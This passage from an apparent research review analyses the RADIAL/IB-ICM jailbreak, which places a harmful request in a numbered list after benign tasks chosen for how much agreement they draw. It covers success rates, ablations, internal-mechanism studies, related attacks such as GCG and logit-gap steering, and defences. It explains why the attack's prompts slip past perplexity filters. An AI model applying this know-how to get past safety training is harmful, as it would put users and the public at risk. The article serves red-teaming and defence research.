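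On GPT-3.5, the only closed model tested, IB-ICM succeeded on 18% of requests, compared with 14% for plain requests. With 100 requests, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so the test doesn't show that the attack had any effect. This matters because the shared ranking was supposed to make attacks possible when the attacker can't see a model's probabilities.

The Llama results are more favourable to IB-ICM. It succeeded on 10% of requests with Llama 2 and 9% with Llama 3, while the two handwritten attacks never succeeded. These rates are low, but a rise from 0 to 9 or 10 successes out of 100 is unlikely to be chance. Du and colleagues did not test GCG here, so it is unclear whether their prompts transfer better than GCG's suffixes.

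### Many successes were only outlines

Some replies that counted as successes gave only a short list of planning steps. Du and colleagues suggest the benign instructions caused this, since many ask for a single sentence and the model may have kept its other answers equally short.

Du and colleagues counted the brief successes by hand. Dividing these counts by the total successes in the main results for the same layouts gives shares of 63% for Baichuan2-7B (46 of 73), 46% for Baichuan2-13B (29 of 63) and 79% for ChatGLM2-6B (46 of 58). The shares are approximate because GPT-4 counted the total successes. For Vicuna-7B, they counted 23 brief successes with two benign instructions and 32 with four, but did not count them for the layout that produced its 66% success rate.

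A stricter judge might have reported much lower rates, because an outline and a full set of instructions count the same under a yes-or-no question about harmful content. The MLCommons scoring guide, for example, distinguishes general background from specific information that would materially help someone cause harm. Short answers did little to hinder an attacker, though, because a follow-up question usually drew more detail.

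### No published replication

No other research group appears to have published a replication of RADIAL or IB-ICM, and Promptfoo's entry lists none. The newest models tested in the conference paper, Llama 3 and Qwen2, date from 2024. There seem to be no published tests on models from 2025 or 2026.

Replications of other jailbreaks have had mixed results. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks, not including RADIAL, and ran them under conditions close to the original ones. The new success rates ranged from 16 percentage points below the published figures to 20 above, with an average absolute difference of 5.7 points. The study left out attacks that need access to a model's internals.

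In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates. They point to differing definitions of success and to older target models that may have been easier to attack. Across eight open models, known attacks raised the average share of unsafe replies only from 11.08% to 18.65%. But the increase was about 21 percentage points for the three models with at most 31 billion parameters, and every open model in the RADIAL experiments falls in that size range. MLCommons keeps its list of attacks secret, so these figures can't be used to judge RADIAL itself.

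## Why the attack works and how it relates to other jailbreaks

Du and colleagues attribute RADIAL's success to a tendency to agree that carries over from the harmless tasks to the harmful request. Other explanations are possible, such as the extra tasks distracting the model or the numbered list leading it to continue past the point where it would normally refuse.

### The choice of tasks matters

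The best evidence for their explanation is an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method and leaves the rest alone. Du and colleagues kept the numbered list but chose the harmless tasks in four ways:

- from the very top of the ranking, as in the real attack
- at random from the tasks that scored 1.1 or higher
- at random from the whole collection
- at random from the tasks that scored 0.6 or lower

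They tried each with two and four tasks, and with the harmful request at the front, middle and end. The average success rate fell in the order listed. The preprint reports this for three models, and the conference paper adds Vicuna-7B.

The most useful comparison is between random high-scoring tasks and random tasks from the whole collection. The real attack puts the same two or four sentences in every prompt, so its result could depend on some quirk of those sentences. Choosing high-scoring tasks at random makes the result less dependent on any particular sentence, although the pool for Baichuan2-13B held only about 25 tasks.

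The ablation shows that the choice of tasks matters, but high-scoring tasks may share more than a tendency to draw agreement. Du and colleagues' high-scoring examples include writing a sentence with a simile and making a creative suggestion, while their low-scoring examples include describing an animal's habits and rewriting a phonetic syllable. Short creative tasks might help the attack for some reason other than drawing agreement.

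The attack skips text-editing tasks, but Du and colleagues don't say whether they also removed these tasks from the random and low-scoring groups. If they left them in, those groups would do worse for a reason unrelated to agreement. A cleaner test would compare high-scoring and low-scoring tasks of the same type and length.

The experiment also counts harmful answers, not signs of agreement. In the sample conversations, a successful reply goes straight to the first harmless answer, without "Sure" or "Certainly", and later starts on the harmful item without any preamble. "Sure" appears only when the user asks a follow-up question. If RADIAL does make models more agreeable, their replies need not contain the phrases used to measure that tendency.

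### Distraction explains part of the effect

Even random tasks drew out some harmful answers. Du and colleagues attribute this to distraction, because the extra tasks divide the model's attention. In their account, high-scoring tasks add to this effect and low-scoring tasks counteract it. Distraction alone would not explain the order of the results, unless high-scoring tasks are also more distracting.

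The preprint also compares RADIAL with the distraction attack. With one attempt per request, RADIAL did better on all five models, by 12 percentage points on ChatGLM2-6B and by as much as 43 on Baichuan2-13B. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of tasks, because the prompts also differed in their order and instructions. The distraction prompt put the harmful request between two random tasks and told the model to ignore those tasks and carry out only the request. RADIAL put the request last and told the model to complete all the tasks.

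Either difference could have affected the results, because the end was usually the best position for the request and the instruction to ignore the other tasks removes the harmless answers from the reply. RADIAL's figure for each model is also the better result from two layouts. The ablation is stronger evidence because it changes the tasks while keeping their number and the position of the request the same.

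### One prompt against successive turns

Du and colleagues also spread the same tasks over a conversation. The model answered the harmless ones in separate turns and received the harmful request last. The success rate dropped sharply with both two and four tasks. They conclude that the harmless tasks have little influence unless they are in the same prompt as the harmful request.

This fits the paper's explanation if the tendency to agree spreads only within a single prompt. But it is not obvious why it would stop there, since in a conversation the model still reads the earlier tasks and its own helpful answers to them.

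Another possible explanation is the list itself. When everything is in one prompt, the reply opens with harmless answers, and the model is already partway through a list when it reaches the harmful item. In a conversation, the harmful request gets its own reply. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a separate reply gives the model a better chance to refuse.

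The effect of position also fits this explanation. None of the four models was most vulnerable with the harmful request at the front, where the model would normally have to answer it first. A general tendency to agree doesn't predict this, since the model reads the whole prompt before it starts to reply. But the list format can't fully explain the attack, because low-scoring tasks were less effective in the same format. One of the sample replies answers two low-scoring tasks and then refuses the third item. The list format and the tendency to agree may well work together.

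A study of newer models suggests that helping with one request doesn't automatically make a model more likely to help with the next. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for negative opinions about real institutions, such as which one of a given kind best fitted an allegation. Each model received a request either alone or after answering a neutral factual question on the same topic.

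The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points, and seven of the drops were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rate, for example, fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. The smallest drop was on Claude Opus 4.8, from 3.7% to zero.

This is only indirect evidence about RADIAL. Jordan asked for opinions rather than dangerous instructions, and the opening question was on the same topic as the request. In RADIAL, the tasks are unrelated to the harmful request, and the attacker selects them for their scores. Jordan leaves testing an unrelated harmless question to future work. Still, the result agrees with the drop that Du and colleagues saw when they moved their tasks into earlier turns.

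### Evidence from inside the models

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied seven jailbreaks, not including RADIAL, on five Llama and Vicuna models. They looked for attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, that strongly influence whether a model favours a word of agreement or a word of refusal.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the affirmation word was "Sure" and the refusal word was "Sorry", and one head stood out for each. The table shows how active the two heads were on different prompts. He and colleagues scaled the scores so that the affirmation head scores 1 on harmless requests and the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful ones. The DeepInception attack uses layered fiction, and GPTFuzz automatically varies handwritten prompts.

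| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 |

He et al. conclude that jailbreaks strengthen affirmation and suppress refusal, which is close to what Du et al. propose, but individual attacks differ. GCG activated the affirmation head almost fully but left the refusal head as active as before, while GPTFuzz mostly suppressed refusal. A model can therefore lean towards both affirmation and refusal at once, or towards neither. RADIAL's tendency score divides one tendency by the other, so it can't distinguish a task that encourages agreement from one that discourages refusal.

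The affirmation head doesn't always express agreement. For Vicuna-7B, the same procedure selected "Title" instead of "Sure", which looks more like the start of a document than a promise to help. Some jailbroken models also refused first and then answered anyway, so the opening of a reply doesn't always determine the rest.

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) developed a way to find a small set of internal changes that makes a jailbroken model refuse again. A Llama chat model needed about six changes on average. They warn against looking for one cause behind all jailbreaks, because different attacks may work through different internal concepts, and one attack may work for some kinds of harmful request but not others. Findings about GCG or DeepInception therefore may not apply to RADIAL.

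Two other studies from 2026 make the list explanation more plausible. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied an attack that inserts "Sure, here is" at the start of the model's reply. On the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, this cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then strengthened the model's internal signal for harm over different parts of a stretch made up of the inserted words and the next 18 tokens. Strengthening it over the first half brought refusals back to 42%, about as much as strengthening it over the whole stretch. Refusals reached only 6% when the signal was strengthened over the second half, even at double strength.

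Kwon also tested why the inserted opening influences the rest of the reply so strongly. In a model without safety training, blocking the early reply's access to the opening cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while a block of equal size elsewhere had no effect. The opening's influence thus seems to come mostly from ordinary text prediction, not from something specific to safety training. In RADIAL, a single harmless answer could take up most of the early part of the reply, where Kwon found refusal easiest to restore, and two finished answers give the model a pattern to continue. But Kwon's opening agrees to the harmful request itself, unlike RADIAL's harmless answers, such as a sentence with a simile.

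Requiring a particular answer format can also suppress refusal without any words of agreement. Epifantsev and colleagues turned hazardous questions into multiple-choice ones and found that it was the instruction to reply with a single letter that suppressed refusal. Only telling Llama-3.1-8B that it was answering a multiple-choice question left much of the refusal in place.

They then switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability that the response would open with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, at least in that model, but refusal did not return in Qwen3-8B. A numbered list is also a much looser format and leaves the model free to decline one item.

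### RADIAL among other jailbreaks

Surveys usually sort jailbreaks by whether they require access to a model's internals (white-box) or only to its inputs and outputs (black-box). *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) places RADIAL among the white-box attacks, in a group based on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities.

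The label describes how the attacker prepares the prompt. Several other attacks in the group interfere with how a model picks its tokens, which Yi and colleagues warn can make the output less fluent. RADIAL only reads the model's probabilities, and only while ranking the tasks. The finished prompt can therefore be used as a black-box attack, although it had little or no effect on GPT-3.5.

Yi and colleagues also call the added tasks "demonstrations". This is misleading, because a demonstration normally pairs a question with an answer for the model to imitate. RADIAL supplies only the tasks, and the model writes all the answers.

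Many-shot jailbreaking works differently, by filling the prompt with invented dialogue in which the model has already answered harmful questions. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) strengthens this approach and suggests that it works by making the model continue a pattern of following instructions. With 64 invented exchanges and three tries per request, the basic version succeeded on 45% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with less than 1% with no exchanges. RADIAL prompts are much shorter and contain no harmful examples.

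Other attacks build on the model's own earlier replies, moving gradually from innocent requests to harmful ones. Jordan cites average success rates of 84% to 94% for such attacks. Earlier turns can therefore help an attacker when they lead towards the harmful request, but RADIAL's unrelated tasks lost much of their effect when placed in earlier turns.

The closest relative in terms of measurement is the attack that Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, describe. They compare refusal with affirmation as RADIAL does, but on the harmful request itself. They take the highest logit among a list of refusal tokens and subtract the highest among a list of affirmation tokens, both for the first token of the reply. Since logits differ from log probabilities only by a constant, the gap is also the logarithm of a ratio:

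$$\Delta_0=\ell_{\text{refusal}}-\ell_{\text{affirm}}=\log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{P_{\text{affirm}}}$$

A positive gap means the leading refusal token is more likely than the leading affirmation token. Before safety training, Llama-3.2-1B had a median gap of 0.8 on 520 harmful requests. After safety training, the median was 12.7, which makes the refusal token about 330,000 times as likely as the affirmation token. Their attack looks for a short suffix that closes the gap.

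Li and Liu also checked that refusals show up in the first token. On plain harmful requests, 92.1% to 98.8% of replies from the three models they checked began with a token on their refusal list. Measuring the gap could test RADIAL directly. If high-scoring tasks make a model more willing to comply, they should narrow the gap on the harmful request. The gap would have to be measured where the answer to the harmful item begins, because the first token of a numbered reply is probably a number.

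The table compares how attackers prepare these prompts.

| Attack | Access while preparing it | What the attacker chooses | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | None | Random tasks | Ordinary sentences |
| RADIAL | Token probabilities | Tasks with high tendency scores | Ordinary sentences |
| GCG | Gradients | A suffix that makes an agreeing opening likely | Mostly gibberish |
| Logit-gap steering | Logits | A suffix that narrows the refusal gap | Usually far more natural than GCG's |
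| PANDAS | The model's replies | The topics of invented exchanges | Long, readable dialogue |

### Defences

RADIAL uses ordinary sentences, so a perplexity filter has little to detect. Du and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of complete GCG and IB-ICM prompts.

| Prompts | Baichuan2-7B | Baichuan2-13B | ChatGLM2-6B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, tuned to each model | 404 | 542 | 11,986 | 5,547 |
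| GCG, ready-made suffix | 3,067 | 3,067 | 3,067 | 3,067 |
| IB-ICM, ranking for each model | 13 | 35 | 29 | 38 |
| IB-ICM, shared ranking | 31 | 35 | 31 | 43 |

The shared ranking should produce the same prompts for every model, as the ready-made suffix does, but their perplexity varies from model to model. The variation is tiny compared with the gap between the methods, so it doesn't change the conclusion.

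Replies to IB-ICM prompts had a perplexity of 12 to 18, while replies to tuned GCG prompts reached 2,523 on ChatGLM2-6B, which suggests that GCG's suffix often made that model write nonsense. This may help explain why tuned GCG did so badly on that model.

Du and colleagues infer from these figures that their prompts evade perplexity filters, but they did not test the prompts against one. Li and Liu tested a published filter against their own attack, logit-gap steering, and against GCG combined with the words "Sure, here's". The filter reduced GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 1.0%, but reduced that of logit-gap steering, with eight suffixes per request, only from 76.9% to 76.0%. RADIAL's prompts would probably get through such a filter too.

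Two recent studies did not test RADIAL, but they show that simple prompts can still get past a model's own refusals. When Li and Liu added only "Sure, here's" to harmful requests, the success rate was 68.9% on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 5.2% on the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. Size made less difference for Llama, where the rate was 58.7% at 1 billion parameters and 56.0% at 70 billion. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven attacks on 510 harmful behaviours. DeepSeek's models resisted some automated attacks but were more vulnerable to handwritten prompts, while GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent.

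A separate safety check could look for harmful content instead of strange text. RADIAL doesn't disguise the harmful request, so software could split the list and check each item without influence from the surrounding tasks. An operator could also have the model answer each item in a separate conversation, which would turn the attack back into a plain harmful request. The five models in the preprint gave harmful answers to only 0% to 9% of those requests. Answering items separately would take extra computing, and it wouldn't work properly for lists whose items depend on each other.

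Checking items one by one can only be as accurate as the checker. Kwon trained a simple detector on a model's internal response to harmful requests from AdvBench. In one test, the detector caught every harmful request and flagged no ordinary ones. But its average score on unsafe requests with different wording was only 0.49 out of 1, and it flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

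Another option is to check the reply, which doesn't depend on how the attacker wrote the prompt. Yi and colleagues describe defences in which a second model screens the first one's output, though they cite an attack designed to get past such a screen. For RADIAL, the check would need to recognise brief outlines as well as full instructions.

Du and colleagues tested neither kind of check. In the preprint they excluded external filters to focus on models' own safety, and in the conference paper they left defences to future work.
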